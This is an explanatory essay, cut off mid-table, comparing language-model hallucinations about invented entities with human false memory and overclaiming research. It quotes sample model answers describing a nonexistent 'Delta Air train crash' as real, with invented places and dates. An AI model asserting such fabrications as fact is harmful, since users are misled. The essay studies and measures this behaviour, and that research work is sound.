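# Predicting which plausible nonexistent entities language models will confidently assert

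## What counts as confidently asserting something that does not exist?

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, answer most factual questions fluently, but some of their answers describe people, diseases, software packages or publications that do not exist. Such answers are usually called hallucinations. The invented things tend to resemble real ones, so it may be possible to predict which of them a given model will assert.

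Jung and Gonen (2026), in *PHANTOMBENCH*, combined fragments of real names into more than 60,000 new ones and asked a range of models about them. One new name was "Delta Air train crash". When asked where it happened, Gemma 3 12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, answered that the crash occurred in North Tarrytown, New York, and was also known as the "North Tarrytown train disaster". Mistral 7B replied that the crash was not widely known, then described a collision involving a Delta shuttle train at Los Angeles International Airport on November 1, 2017. Qwen 3 8B replied that no well-documented event of that name appeared to exist, but went on to describe a derailment near the Atlanta airport that briefly grounded a Delta plane. Researchers use different definitions, so these answers could count as one, two or three errors.

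A nonexistent entity is a named thing for which some stated check finds no counterpart in the world, though the check can miss things that exist. Jung and Gonen searched a corpus of 3.4 billion documents and kept only the names with no exact match. When they ran a web search on part of the collection, it flagged 4.6% as existing.

A language model stores what it has learned in its parameters, billions of numbers that training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Given a question, the model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. A question about where something happened makes place names probable whether or not it happened, and nothing in this procedure looks the event up. Many chat products now search the web first, and Jung and Gonen noticed that they then often refuse to describe the invented thing, probably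 because the search finds nothing.

A model's knowledge boundary is the limit of what its parameters can supply. *Benchmarking Knowledge Boundary for Large Language Models* (2024) defines it by behavior, placing a fact inside the boundary if at least one phrasing of the question gets the right answer with a probability above some threshold. A survey, *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (2024), describes three nested boundaries. The widest contains whatever humans know and can express as question and answer. The next contains the part of that knowledge held in one model's parameters, and the narrowest contains what the model gets right on every phrasing that testers try. The location of the Delta Air train crash falls outside all three because there was no such crash, but a model can still respond well by doubting the event.

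### Names in the question and names in the answer

"Delta Air train crash" is a supplied name because it came from the user, and the model's error is to accept it. The model itself came up with "North Tarrytown train disaster", which makes that a produced name.

A single answer can accept a nonexistent entity supplied in the prompt and also invent another, or it can reject the supplied one and still invent another. Mistral's reply casts doubt on the supplied event and then invents a collision. Anyone counting errors therefore has to define the unit first. Jung and Gonen count answers, and define their hallucination rate as the share that do not abstain. They also read 64 abstaining answers by hand and found false or nonexistent content in 17.2% of them, which their rate does not count.

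Psychologists similarly distinguish recognition tests, in which a person judges whether a given word was on a list studied earlier, from recall tests, in which the person produces the words unaided. Accepting a supplied name resembles false recognition, and producing a name resembles false recall. One difference is that a list experiment tests memory of one episode, whereas a user who asks a model about a train crash wants to know about the world, not whether the name occurred in the training data.

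When testers supply the names, they also know how many chances the model had to err. They can't count those chances when the model produces the names itself, because nobody has a list of all the names it might have produced.

### Confident errors and expressed uncertainty

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, propose defining a hallucination as a confident incorrect response, and they count a response as confident if it does not explicitly express uncertainty. Confidence in this sense depends on the response's wording, not on the model's internal probabilities. Under this definition, "I don't know" is not a hallucination, and neither is a wrong guess that begins "I am not sure but maybe".

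There are two decent reasons for this definition, though it may look crude. Current models are almost always fluent, so a definition that required only a plausible-sounding error would exclude almost nothing. An error stated without hedging also gives the reader no cue to check it. Kim and colleagues also had models rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. The ratings were high for wrong answers and close to zero when the model declined to answer, so they added little information beyond the wording of the answers.

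Much of the literature uses the term "hallucination" differently. Kim and colleagues audited 91 papers with the word in their titles, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. They found that 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error and 40% as any factual error, however confidently stated. The rest meant unfaithfulness to a source text or inconsistency within an answer. Only 23% treated detecting hallucinations as distinct from estimating uncertainty. Of 24 first authors who answered a survey, 23 thought the two should be kept separate and four reported doing so in their own work. The survey is small, but the audit alone is enough reason not to compare hallucination rates across papers without checking what each one counts as a hallucination.

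Kim and colleagues then sort confident errors with what they call a re-elicitation test, which repeats the question in other words, with other instructions and sampling settings, and adds no hints. If any variant gets the right answer, the original error was a semantic illusion. The name comes from a well-known effect in people, who readily answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, though they know it was Noah. If every variant gets a confident wrong answer, the error is a confabulation, a clinical term for the false stories that some patients with brain damage tell, without meaning to deceive, to fill gaps in memory. If no variant gets the right answer but at least one draws an admission of doubt, Kim and colleagues label the case expressed uncertainty and do not count it as hallucination.

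These labels depend on which instructions and paraphrases the tester tried. When all the instructions asked only for an answer, the trivia questions that two small models got wrong were 36% confabulation, 62% semantic illusion and 2% expressed uncertainty. Adding one instruction that invited the model to write "I don't know" if uncertain changed the shares to 4%, 64% and 32%. Part of the drop in confabulation comes from the labeling rule, because a single admission of doubt under any condition removes a question from that class. Adding paraphrases can also move a question from confabulation to semantic illusion but never back, so Kim and colleagues treat the confabulation rate as an upper bound on what the model cannot reach. In their tests, the labels settled after about ten paraphrases.

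This scheme assumes that the question has a right answer, but the Delta Air train crash never happened, so it has no location. For a nonexistent entity, the correct response is a denial or another abstention, meaning an answer that calls the thing unknown, doubtful or nonexistent and does not describe it. Expressed uncertainty, which is a separate outcome for ordinary questions, therefore counts as correct here. Describing the crash under one phrasing and abstaining under another is the counterpart of a semantic illusion, and describing it under every phrasing is the counterpart of a confabulation. Paraphrases still may not contain hints. "Did the Delta Air train crash really happen?" is not a paraphrase of "Where did the Delta Air train crash happen?", because it drops the assumption that there was a crash.

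Some answers are borderline. Jung and Gonen count it as abstention when a model treats the thing as real but declines to give the requested attribute, such as by saying that a made-up term has no particular release date. Under the stricter wording above, that model has accepted the name, so their rates are if anything a little low by this standard. A model may also describe a real thing with a similar name without mentioning the switch. In Jung and Gonen's example, a question about "deathinducing excitation" can lead a model to describe the death-inducing signaling complex, which is real in cell biology. They reasonably leave such swaps outside their framework, though a user could easily miss the substitution.

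### Rate, question and item

"Predicting hallucinations" can mean at least three things. The least demanding is predicting the overall rate. Gemma 3 12B failed to abstain in 73.3% of its answers across the PhantomBench names, and a forecaster who guessed 70% would have been close without predicting the result for any particular name.

A harder task is to predict which questions the model will get wrong. Predicting which nonexistent entity it will assert is harder still. An item-level forecast is a probability, set before the model answers, that it will assert a particular nonexistent entity.

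Success at predicting one of these does not imply success at predicting the next. Suppose a model accepts 33 of 100 invented names. A forecaster who assigned each name a probability of 33% would have the rate exactly right but would give no information about which 33 the model accepts. When the question supplies the name, predicting an error on the question is nearly the same as predicting the item, because the error is accepting that name. When the model produces the name, the two predictions differ. A forecaster could be nearly certain that a request for ten articles on an obscure topic will draw at least one invented title, and have no idea what the title will be.

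### Telling real from invented, and being willing to answer

A count of the invented names a model accepts means little unless we also know how it treats real ones, because a model that abstains on everything accepts no invented names but is useless. Psychologists ran into the same problem with people. *The Over-Claiming Technique* (Paulhus, Harms and colleagues, 2003) describes a questionnaire on which respondents rate their familiarity with 150 items, such as names, events, books and products, from "never heard of it" to "know it very well". Thirty of the items do not exist. Earlier researchers had scored only the claims about nonexistent items. Paulhus and colleagues objected that this score often rises and falls with the claims about real items, so it does not separate a habit of claiming too much from honest reports of knowledge.

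Their remedy was signal detection theory, which Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, set out in practical form. The theory assumes that every item evokes some degree of familiarity. Real items evoke more on average, but the two groups overlap, and the respondent says "yes" whenever familiarity exceeds a threshold, the criterion. Let H be the share of real items that the respondent treats as known (the hit rate) and F the share of invented items that the respondent treats as known (the false-alarm rate). Then

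d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z converts a share into standard deviations on the normal curve: z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) about −1. The first quantity, d′, measures how well the respondent tells real from invented, and a value of 0 means not at all. The second, c, locates the criterion. A negative c means a leaning towards "yes", and a positive c means caution.

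Take two hypothetical models, each tested on equal numbers of real and invented names.

| | H | F | z(H) | z(F) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1.64 | −0.44 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| Model B | 0.70 | 0.07 | 0.52 | −1.48 | 2.0 | +0.5 |

Models A and B distinguish real names from invented ones about equally well. Model B looks almost five times as reliable on invented names alone because it answers less readily. It also fails to treat 30% of the real names as known, compared with 5% for model A.

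Jung and Gonen found that the models that abstained most on invented names, among them Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. *AgentAbstain* (2026) applies the two formulas to tasks that an AI agent should sometimes decline. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, d′ rose from 1.37 to 1.78 and c rose from 0.13 to 0.47. Here a "yes" is an abstention, so a higher c means a stronger leaning towards acting. (In *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a "yes" is an action, so a positive c means a leaning towards caution.) These values imply that GPT-5.5 declined about 66% of the tasks it should have declined, down from about 71%. Missed abstentions alone would therefore suggest that the model had got worse, even though it had become better at telling which tasks to decline.

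The criterion depends more on the respondent than on the item. In a pilot study of 44 students, Paulhus and colleagues found that the same people over-claimed across all ten subject areas, and that their bias scores correlated at 0.80 over eight weeks. A criterion this stable would help predict how often a respondent accepts invented names, but not which ones, because the same threshold applies to every name. Predicting which 33 of 100 invented names model A will accept requires knowing how familiar each name appears to that model, and d′ and c only summarize the real and invented names as groups.

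The formulas assume that familiarity follows a normal curve with the same spread for real and invented names. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) uses signal detection theory as a measuring framework, without claiming that models work this way internally. It tested three small models in 168,000 trivia trials and found unequal spreads in every condition. The spread of the evidence for incorrect answers was 0.52 to 0.84 times that for correct ones. Names may behave differently from trivia answers. But if the spread for invented names were 0.6 times that for real ones, and model A became more cautious until it accepted only 7% of invented names, it would still treat about 85% of real names as known. Its d′ would then be 2.5 instead of 2.1, although it would be no better at telling real names from invented ones. Modest differences in d′ between a bold model and a cautious one therefore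 probably deserve little weight.

A perfect score is also a problem, because z(F) is infinite if a model accepts none of 100 invented names. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the common fix is to count half an acceptance instead of zero, which makes F 0.005. This fix doesn't work when the model produces the names itself, because F is the share of a test's invented names that the model accepts, and there is no fixed list of names to calculate it from.

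## Which absent words do people falsely recall, and can that be predicted?

People trying to recall a list of words they have just heard sometimes add a word that was not on it. As with the names a model produces, nobody has a list of the possible errors. The psychologist James Deese avoided this difficulty in 1959 by choosing the absent word first. He took a word such as "needle", looked up the 12 words people most often associate with it, and had participants listen to those 12 words, without "needle", and then recall as many as they could.

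Deese made 36 such lists. People falsely recalled "needle" in 42% of attempts to recall its list, but never falsely recalled "butterfly", although he had built its list in the same way. Backward associative strength, which is how readily the words on a list bring the absent word to mind, accounted for about three quarters of the variation in false recall among lists (r = 0.87, r² ≈ 0.76).

Deese cared mainly about how associations help ordinary recall, and he made little of this result. Few others noticed it until 1995, when Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott revived the method, which psychologists now call the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) procedure. Coane, McBride and colleagues (2021) counted more than 2,450 citations of the 1995 paper in *Manipulations of List Type in the DRM Paradigm*.

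### One list, step by step

The list for the absent word "sleep" starts with "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", and the other ten words include "snooze", "blanket", "doze", "nap" and "peace". Participants hear the 15 words and immediately write down all they can remember, in any order. The instructions tell them to write only words they are sure they heard. In the published norms for this list, 61% of participants wrote "sleep" anyway, the same as the average for words that were on the list. Psychologists call an absent word like this a critical lure.

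Backward associative strength comes from other people, who never hear the list. They read single words and write down the first word that each brings to mind. For "nap", 73% wrote "sleep". The figure was 68% for "doze", 64% for "bed", 2% for "blanket" and zero for "peace". The strength of a whole list is the average over its n words:

B = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

where pᵢ is the share of people who answer word i with the lure. For "sleep" the 15 shares add up to 6.47, so B is 0.431.

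The direction matters because experimenters build the lists the other way, from the lure to its associates. When given a word to read, 43.5% of people answer "sweet" to "bitter", but only 2% answer "bitter" to "sweet". "Sweet" therefore comes first in the list for "bitter" but rarely brings "bitter" to mind.

### The 1995 experiments

Roediger and McDermott first reused the six Deese lists that had produced the most false recall. In a second experiment they used 24 lists of 15 words, and participants recalled some lists immediately but did arithmetic after others. Both experiments ended with a recognition test in which participants judged studied words, lures and other unstudied words as old or new.

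| | False recall of lures | False recognition of lures | Correct recognition of studied words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 40% | 84% | 86% |
| Experiment 2, after recall | 55% | 81% | 79% |
| Experiment 2, after arithmetic | no recall test | 72% | 65% |

The recognition figures in the first two rows are probably a little high because many participants had just written the lure down. In the arithmetic condition, where they had not, false recognition was still 72%. Participants called only 16% of the lures old when they had not heard the matching list, so words like "sleep" are not hard to reject in general.

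In the first experiment, participants were also sure they had heard 58% of the lures, compared with 75% of the studied words. In the second, for each word they said they had heard, they chose between "remember", meaning they could bring back the experience of hearing it, and "know", meaning they were confident they had heard it but could not bring back the experience. After a recall test, they claimed to remember 58% of the lures and 57% of the studied words. When they had done arithmetic instead of the recall test, they claimed to remember 38% of the lures and 41% of the studied words. In the studies that Coane and colleagues review, warning people about the illusion beforehand reduced it but did not remove it.

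### Why some lists work and others do not

All these lists are built the same way, but their effects differ widely. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott published rates for 36 of them in *Norms for word lists that create false memories* (1999). Roediger and David Gallo then built 19 more with weak backward strength, including those for "wish", "whiskey" and "bitter".

| Lure | Backward strength (B) | Studied words recalled | False recall | False recognition |
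|---|---|---|---|---|
| window | 0.184 | 63% | 65% | 84% |
| sleep | 0.431 | 61% | 61% | 80% |
| sweet | 0.172 | 63% | 54% | 78% |
| wish | 0.012 | 58% | 29% | 80% |
| king | 0.230 | 65% | 10% | 27% |
| whiskey | 0.022 | 72% | 3% | 53% |
| bitter | 0.011 | 68% | 1% | 26% |

Recall and recognition need separate forecasts. For example, hardly anyone recalled "whiskey" unaided, but more than half of the participants accepted it when it appeared on the recognition test.

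In 2001 Roediger, Jason Watson, McDermott and Gallo ran a multiple regression on all 55 lists, which finds the weighted sum of several measures that best matches an outcome. Three of their seven measures were the lure's length, how common it is and how concrete its meaning is. The other four were the list's backward strength, its forward strength (how readily the lure brings the list words to mind), the number of associations among the list words, and the share of list words that participants recalled correctly.

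Together, the seven measures explained 68% of the variation in false recall, but only two clearly contributed independently of the others. Backward strength had a correlation of 0.73 with false recall and a standardized weight of 0.70, so if one list was a standard deviation higher than another in backward strength and equal on the other six measures, its predicted false recall was 0.70 standard deviations higher. Correct recall had a correlation of −0.43 and a weight of −0.40, so people falsely recalled the lure less often on lists whose real words they remembered better. Longer lures were also falsely recalled less often (a correlation of −0.37), but this relation disappeared once the regression accounted for the other measures. Forward strength hardly mattered, but these lists were a poor test of it because their builders had always chosen strong forward associates.

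The regression explained 68% of the variation in false recall. Noise in the data limits how much any predictor could explain, and standard test theory would put that cap at 90% or higher. The regression therefore captured at most about three quarters of the explainable variation, which is still a lot for a psychological experiment. Roediger and colleagues argued for a cap of 81%, which would raise the share to 84%. They got 81% by squaring 0.90, the correlation between false-recall rates from two halves of the data. That cap looks too low, because the squared correlation measures how well one noisy half predicts the other, whereas a perfect predictor would contain no noise. The regression's prediction for a list was typically off by about 11 percentage points.

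A forecast made in advance should be expected to do less well, for two reasons. First, correct recall of the list is known only once people take the test. Backward strength, which is available beforehand, explains about 53% of the variation in false recall on its own. Second, much of backward strength's success comes from separating the 19 deliberately weak lists, where false recall averaged 10%, from the 36 older ones, where it averaged 40%. Among the older lists alone, the correlation between backward strength and false recall, calculated from the published values, is only about 0.38. Backward strength is therefore good for telling a list that will fool people from one that probably won't, but fairly poor for ranking lists that all have some strength.

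Some individual words also have false recall rates that none of the seven measures obviously explains. "King" has more backward strength than "window" but was falsely recalled less than a sixth as often. "Wish" and "justice" have almost no backward strength, yet about 30% of participants falsely recalled them.

The evidence is mixed on how associations among the list words affect false recall. In another study from 1959, Deese found that lists with stronger internal associations produced fewer intrusions (a correlation of −0.48), but that the intrusions people did make were more often the same word (0.55). If so, stronger associations can make errors rarer but easier to predict. A later experiment by other researchers also found less false recall on densely connected lists, but the 2001 regression found almost no relation (0.04 in size).

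False recognition was harder to predict than false recall. The same seven measures explained 48% of its variation, with weights of 0.38 for backward strength and −0.55 for correct recall of the list. Participants in these norms always took a recall test first, which may account for some of the similarity between the recall and recognition results.

### Activation or gist?

The usual explanation for the role of backward strength is spreading activation, in which hearing a word partly activates the words linked to it in memory. "Nap", "doze" and "bed" each pass some activation to "sleep", and by the end of the list "sleep" may be as active as the words the person heard. Whether the person writes it down also depends on source monitoring, or judging whether they heard the word or only thought of it. Good memory for the real words would help with that judgment, which fits the negative weight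 in the regression.

Fuzzy-trace theory instead proposes that people store both a verbatim trace of the particular words they experienced and a gist trace of what the words were about. "Sleep" fits the gist of its list, so a person who relies on gist will accept it, but verbatim memory of the list can help them reject it.

The activation account is better suited to forecasting, because free-association tests measure backward strength before anyone hears the list. Roediger and colleagues objected that nobody had given a comparable measure of gist. Saying that people falsely remember "sweet" more often than "bitter" because its list has a stronger gist is circular if those false memories are the only evidence of the stronger gist. If backward strength is used to measure gist, the two accounts make the same forecast. The objection is somewhat weaker now, because later studies cited by Coane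 and colleagues found more false memories on lists with a more coherent theme.

The accounts can differ on which kind of relation between words leads to false recall. A list for "fruit" can consist of kinds of fruit, which share a meaning, or of words such as "pie", "basket" and "bowl", which merely go with it. Early comparisons found more false memories from the second kind of list, which seemed to support association, but those lists also had more backward strength. One group of researchers matched the lists on backward strength and found no difference, although another group did report one. A clean comparison is difficult because most words that go together are also related in meaning.

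In *Associative strength or gist extraction*, Oliveira, Albuquerque and Saraiva (2019) gave 40 students lists of 12 words, six associated with one lure and six with another. One list ran from "rapid", "snail" and "turtle" to "cake", "sugar" and "honey", with "slow" and "sweet" as the lures. If activation causes false recall, students should recall both lures about equally often. If people instead extract a single theme from the opening words, they should recall the first lure more often. The students falsely recalled the first lure 18% of the time and the second 8%. But activation could also produce this pattern, because the students remembered the opening words of each list well, and those words were the most strongly associated with the first lure. A further experiment weakens that explanation, since students still recalled the first lure more often when all the words had equal associative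 strength. Oliveira and colleagues nevertheless concluded that both theories could explain their results.

Testing memory after a delay should distinguish the theories better. Gist is supposed to fade more slowly than verbatim detail, so false memories should outlast true ones. The activation account does not generally predict a difference. *The Trajectory of Targets and Critical Lures in the Deese/Roediger–McDermott Paradigm* (Coburn, Dogra and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 40 articles that tested memory at more than one delay. In one experiment, correct recall fell over 30 seconds while false recall held steady, until the two were equal. In another, false recall was as high after three weeks as it had been at the start. A third used songs by popular artists but left out each artist's biggest hit. Participants falsely recalled 5% of the missing hits after five minutes and more after a week,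 when they had also forgotten some of the songs they had heard.

In contrast, one study found that both kinds of recall declined within two days, and another found that false recall fell between two weeks and two months while correct recall did not. Coburn and colleagues conclude that lures do last longer than studied words. They also point out that activation theory can account for this, since a lure activated by many list words might leave a stronger trace than any single list word.

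Evidence from very short delays and exposures favors the activation account but does not settle it. False memories can appear within three or four seconds of a four-word list, when verbatim memory should still be fresh. In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items* (1998), Seamon, Luo and Gallo showed words for as little as 20 milliseconds each to test whether people would still make the error if they could not recognize the list. Participants falsely recognized related words in every condition. They probably could not have worked out a theme deliberately at that speed, but they may have extracted the gist quickly and automatically.

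The evidence so far hasn't settled which theory is right, but that matters less for predicting which word will intrude, because both theories point to the word that the whole list has in common.

### Words without associations

Free-association norms cover only words that somebody has tested. They are no use for an invented name, because people can't answer with a name that nobody has made up yet, so its backward strength is zero. Yet Coane and colleagues cite an experiment in which people formed false memories after studying lists of non-words, a result that a forecast based on backward strength alone would rule out.

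Global matching models can explain this, since they do not require the lure to exist in memory beforehand. In these models, a person who sees a test item compares it with every stored item at once and adds up the similarities:

F(x) = s(x, 1) + s(x, 2) + … + s(x, n)

Here s(x, i) is the similarity between the test item x and stored item i, and a higher total F makes x feel more familiar. If a lure has a similarity of 0.3 to each of 15 studied words, its total is 4.5. A studied word has a similarity of 1 to itself, but if its similarity to each of the other 14 is only 0.2, its total is 3.8, so the lure feels more familiar than the studied word. The calculation depends only on how much x resembles what is in memory, not on whether x is a real word.

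The similarities can come from word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a program derives from the contexts in which words appear in a large body of text. Words that occur in similar contexts get similar numbers, so a researcher can calculate a similarity for any two words the program has processed, without asking people for associations. If an invented word never appears in the text, the researcher can compare spellings instead.

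In *A global matching model of choice and response times*, Osth, Zhang and Williams combine meaning and spelling in one model. A weight, w, sets the balance for each person, with similarity depending almost entirely on meaning when w is near 1 and on spelling when it is near 0. They tested people on lists of the "sleep" type and on lists of words that differed by only a letter or two. In two experiments, the fitted model's false recognition rates for lures correlated with individual participants' rates at 0.85 to 0.94.

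Osth and colleagues had fitted the model to the same participants' responses, and the high correlations show that it reproduces which people make more errors. Deese's question was which words people falsely recall, and the correlations do not show that the model can predict, for example, that "window" will fool more people than "king". People who made many errors on one type of list also tended to make many on the other, with a correlation of 0.73 in one of the experiments. As with over-claiming on questionnaires, some of the variation comes from the person rather than the item.

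### What the forecasts needed

Deese and his successors could forecast false recall because they controlled the study list. They knew which words each participant had just heard, so they could calculate how strongly those words bring the lure to mind. Without the list, a forecaster would know only general facts about the lure, such as that "sleep" is a common word with many associates. But in the regression, a lure's frequency, length and concreteness added almost nothing to the prediction once the list was known.

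The researchers also needed association data from people outside the experiment. If they had inferred the associative strength of "nap" or "doze" from the false recalls, the correlation would have been partly circular. One group's free-association answers help predict what another group will think of because people who speak the same language have broadly similar associations.

Finally, they needed many participants to estimate the rate for each list, because a single person either writes "sleep" or does not. If the true rate for a list is 40%, a sample of 50 people will typically miss it by about 7 percentage points, and a sample of 200 by about 3.5. With smaller groups, sampling error would have hidden the differences among lists. Even a well-measured rate leaves one person's response uncertain. Someone who predicts that every participant given the "sleep" list will write "sleep" will be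 wrong 39% of the time.

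## Why do people not notice that the memory is false?

When "sleep" comes to mind during a recall test, the person has to decide whether they heard it or only thought of it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) give the standard account of that decision in *Source Monitoring*. They hold that memories do not include a record of their source, so people infer where a thought came from based on what the thought is like, and are sometimes wrong.

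### Cues to the origin of a thought

A memory of something a person saw or heard tends to include sights, sounds, a place and a time. A memory of something they imagined tends to have fewer of these details and more traces of mental effort, such as the work of forming a picture. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no images, and may therefore conclude that it was on the radio, not television.

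These differences hold only on average, since some dreams are more vivid than some waking events. Judging a memory's source is a lot like telling real names from invented ones, because in both tasks the two groups overlap and the person sets the criterion.

Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia article also titled *Source Monitoring*, distinguish quick judgments from slow ones. People usually judge a memory quickly, by how it feels. Sometimes they judge more slowly and look for more information. For example, someone who vividly remembers Frank talking to Paul at a party may then recall that Frank was out of town. People are more likely to look for more information when a mistake would have serious consequences.

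People misjudge where a memory came from more often when they are distracted during the event or the test, have little time, accept weak evidence, or must choose between similar sources. They can also misjudge it when a thought arose as an ordinary part of understanding. In a 1973 experiment, people heard that a man dropped a delicate glass pitcher on the floor, and later they often remembered hearing that he broke it. They had probably inferred the breakage so easily that they kept no memory of inferring it.

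People can also name the right source without remembering anything about the episode. *Source memory for advertisements* describes how people may credit a left-wing newspaper with a statement only because the statement suits the newspaper's politics. Such guesses are often right, because newspapers mostly print what readers expect of them. To show that someone remembers a source, researchers therefore need test items whose content gives no clue to it.

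### An activated word and a failed check

Activation-monitoring theory combines this account with spreading activation. A false recall needs two things to happen: the list has to bring the lure to mind, and the person then has to mistake it for a word they heard. In symbols,

P(false recall) = P(lure comes to mind) × P(person accepts it, given that it comes to mind)

Recall rates alone cannot show how often "sleep" came to mind or how often participants accepted it when it did. The published rate, 61% of participants writing it down, would result if it came to mind for 80% and 76% of those accepted it, or if it came to mind for everyone and 61% accepted it.

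Coane and colleagues review evidence that activation is automatic. People still form false memories when they study the list with divided attention, or when they do another task with the words without trying to learn them. The check takes effort, and errors increase when it fails.

Backward associative strength mainly affects whether the lure comes to mind. People would rarely falsely recall a lure they found easy to reject, however strongly its list suggested it. This may be one reason people recalled "king" much less often than "window", though the recall data cannot confirm it.

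It is hard to spot a false memory by looking for details, partly because people attach details from the list to the lure. In *Critical lure source details are "correctly" attributed*, participants credited lures with the source details of the related lists, although the lures were not on those lists. This fits the 1995 finding that people claimed to remember the experience of hearing 58% of the lures.

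A more reliable check is to recall something that rules the candidate out. *Individual Differences in Disqualifying Monitoring Underlie False Recognition* (Ball, Robison and colleagues, 2021) links differences in this ability to errors on two kinds of lure. One is the "sleep" kind, and the other recombines parts of studied words. For example, people who have studied "nosebleed" and "skydive" may claim to have studied "nosedive", but someone who recalls that "nose" came with "bleed" can reject "nosedive". Jung and Gonen's invented names are the same kind of recombination.

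### What warnings can and cannot do

Coburn and colleagues describe a typical warning experiment, in which researchers tell participants that the words on each list are associated, that the test will include associated words that were not on the list, and that they should try not to choose those words.

*Understanding Older Adults' Memory Distortion in the Light of Stereotype Threat* reports that some false memories remain even when the warning comes after the list, just before the test. Researchers think such warnings work by reducing bias. In one experiment in *Context reinstatement increases true and false recognition of associated words*, participants judged each word individually while studying it. Before the test, the experimenters also warned them that seeing the original background again could make related words seem old. The illusion was smaller but still robust. Because the experiment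 changed the study task and the warning together, it does not show how much each contributed.

The 1995 results suggest why caution is not enough. After a recall test, participants called 81% of lures and 79% of studied words "old", so d′ between studied words and lures was close to zero (about −0.1). A person who responds to a warning only by requiring words to feel more familiar will therefore reject studied words about as often as lures. Telling the two apart takes evidence that differs between them, which a warning given after the list can't provide.

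A warning before study should help more, because people can guess the missing theme word as they listen and note that it was absent. But to do this they have to think of the word, such as "sleep", and they may later forget that it was absent while it still feels familiar.

### More distinctive study material

Another approach is to give the check better evidence by changing how people study, for example by having them rate how pleasant each word is or solve an anagram to find it. In the meta-analysis *Effects of distinctive encoding on correct and false memory*, Huff, Bodner and Fawcett (2014) found less false recognition after such tasks than after simply reading the list.

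They attribute the reduction to both stages of the error. People who concentrate on individual words pay less attention to what the words have in common, so the list brings the lure to mind less strongly. These people also use the distinctiveness heuristic. Someone who remembers solving anagrams for "nap" and "doze" expects to remember solving one for "sleep", and rejects the word when no such memory comes.

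Distinctive tasks work better than caution, because a stricter criterion for recognizing an item lowers correct recognition along with false recognition. *Reducing False Recognition in the Deese-Roediger/McDermott Paradigm* describes experiments in which three such tasks each raised correct recognition and lowered false recognition, which a stricter criterion alone could not do.

The benefit of distinctive study depends on the experiment's design. Huff and colleagues found that people who studied some lists distinctively and others plainly had more false memories for the distinctive lists, and fewer for the plain ones, than separate groups who studied every list the same way. People may be applying one standard to the whole test, however they studied each list.

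### Claiming to know things that do not exist

Someone unsure whether "sleep" was on the list can try to remember the list, but someone unsure whether they have heard of "annualized credit" has no single episode to recall. Claiming to know a made-up term like this is called overclaiming, and it is the closest human counterpart to a model accepting a name supplied to it.

In their first main study with a questionnaire of 120 real and 30 invented items, Paulhus and colleagues counted any rating above "never heard of it" as a claim to know the item. The 137 students claimed to know 44% of the real items and 25% of the invented ones. Those averages give a d′ of about 0.5, so the students were poor at telling real items from invented ones at this lenient cutoff. The d′ is lower partly because the students had never encountered many of the real items.

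In a second study, Paulhus and colleagues warned some students that certain items did not exist, and told others only that certain items were very difficult. Students who noticed the warning claimed less. The standardized effect was 0.19, or about 0.4 standard deviations if the groups were of similar size. In a third study, all 76 students received the warning and answered anonymously, yet they overclaimed more when asked to make a good impression than when asked to be honest, so some overclaiming is a choice about how to appear rather than a mistake about what one knows.

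Paulhus and colleagues found that narcissists overclaimed more, with or without a warning. That link may not be general, since *Overclaiming is not related to dark triad personality traits* found no relation between overclaiming and those traits, which include narcissism. It did find a medium-sized correlation between overclaiming and confidence.

In one experiment in *When Knowledge Knows No Bounds* (Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning, 2015), 100 people rated their general knowledge of personal finance and then their knowledge of 15 financial terms, three of which were invented: "pre-rated stocks", "fixed-rate deduction" and "annualized credit" (described in more detail in the Association for Psychological Science's *Self-Proclaimed Experts More Vulnerable to the Illusion of Knowledge*). People who rated their general knowledge higher claimed to know more about the invented terms, and their actual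 knowledge did not explain the difference. People who rated their knowledge of a particular field, such as biology, higher also overclaimed more in that field.

In another experiment, researchers warned 49 people that some terms would be made up. Those who considered themselves experts were still more likely to claim to know made-up terms such as "meta-toxins" and "bio-sexual". The warning may have reduced such claims overall, but it did not weaken the link between self-rated expertise and overclaiming, which makes it less likely that self-described experts were simply trying to impress the researchers.

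To test whether feeling knowledgeable makes people claim knowledge they don't have, Atir and colleagues gave people an easy geography quiz, a hard one or none. Those who took the easy quiz thought they knew more about geography, and they claimed more knowledge of invented places such as Cashmere, Oregon. There is a real Cashmere in neighboring Washington, so some of the familiarity may have been genuine. But everyone rated the same names, so this cannot easily explain why the easy quiz made a difference.

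People may judge what they know partly by inference. Someone who vaguely remembers seeing "fixed-rate" and "deduction", and who believes they know about finance, may conclude that they have probably seen the whole term. By contrast, in *Does expertise protect against overclaiming false knowledge?*, Atir, Rosenzweig and Dunning (2024) found that true experts overclaimed less, especially if they also regarded themselves as experts.

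These findings help predict who will overclaim and in which field, but not whether a person will claim "annualized credit" and reject "pre-rated stocks".

### False memories that many people share

Some false memories about the world are so common that we can predict which items people will misremember. The Mandela effect is named after Nelson Mandela, whom many people wrongly remember dying in prison. In *The Visual Mandela Effect as Evidence for Shared and Specific False Memories*, Prasad and Bainbridge (2022) showed 100 adults three versions of each of 40 images of familiar logos and characters and asked which one was correct. For seven images, people preferred one particular wrong version to the correct one.

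Clearer Thinking's *Report #8* repeated the experiment with 389 people. The group found an error in the original statistics, and correcting it reduced the number of images showing the effect from seven to six. In the new data, all seven still showed the effect, as did one more. The percentages below are calculated from the group's test statistics.

| Image | Original: favored wrong version | Original: correct version | Repeat: favored wrong version | Repeat: correct version |
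|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-3PO | 73% | 18% | 70% | 22% |
| Curious George | 70% | 23% | 70% | 28% |
| Volkswagen logo | 65% | 26% | 65% | 29% |
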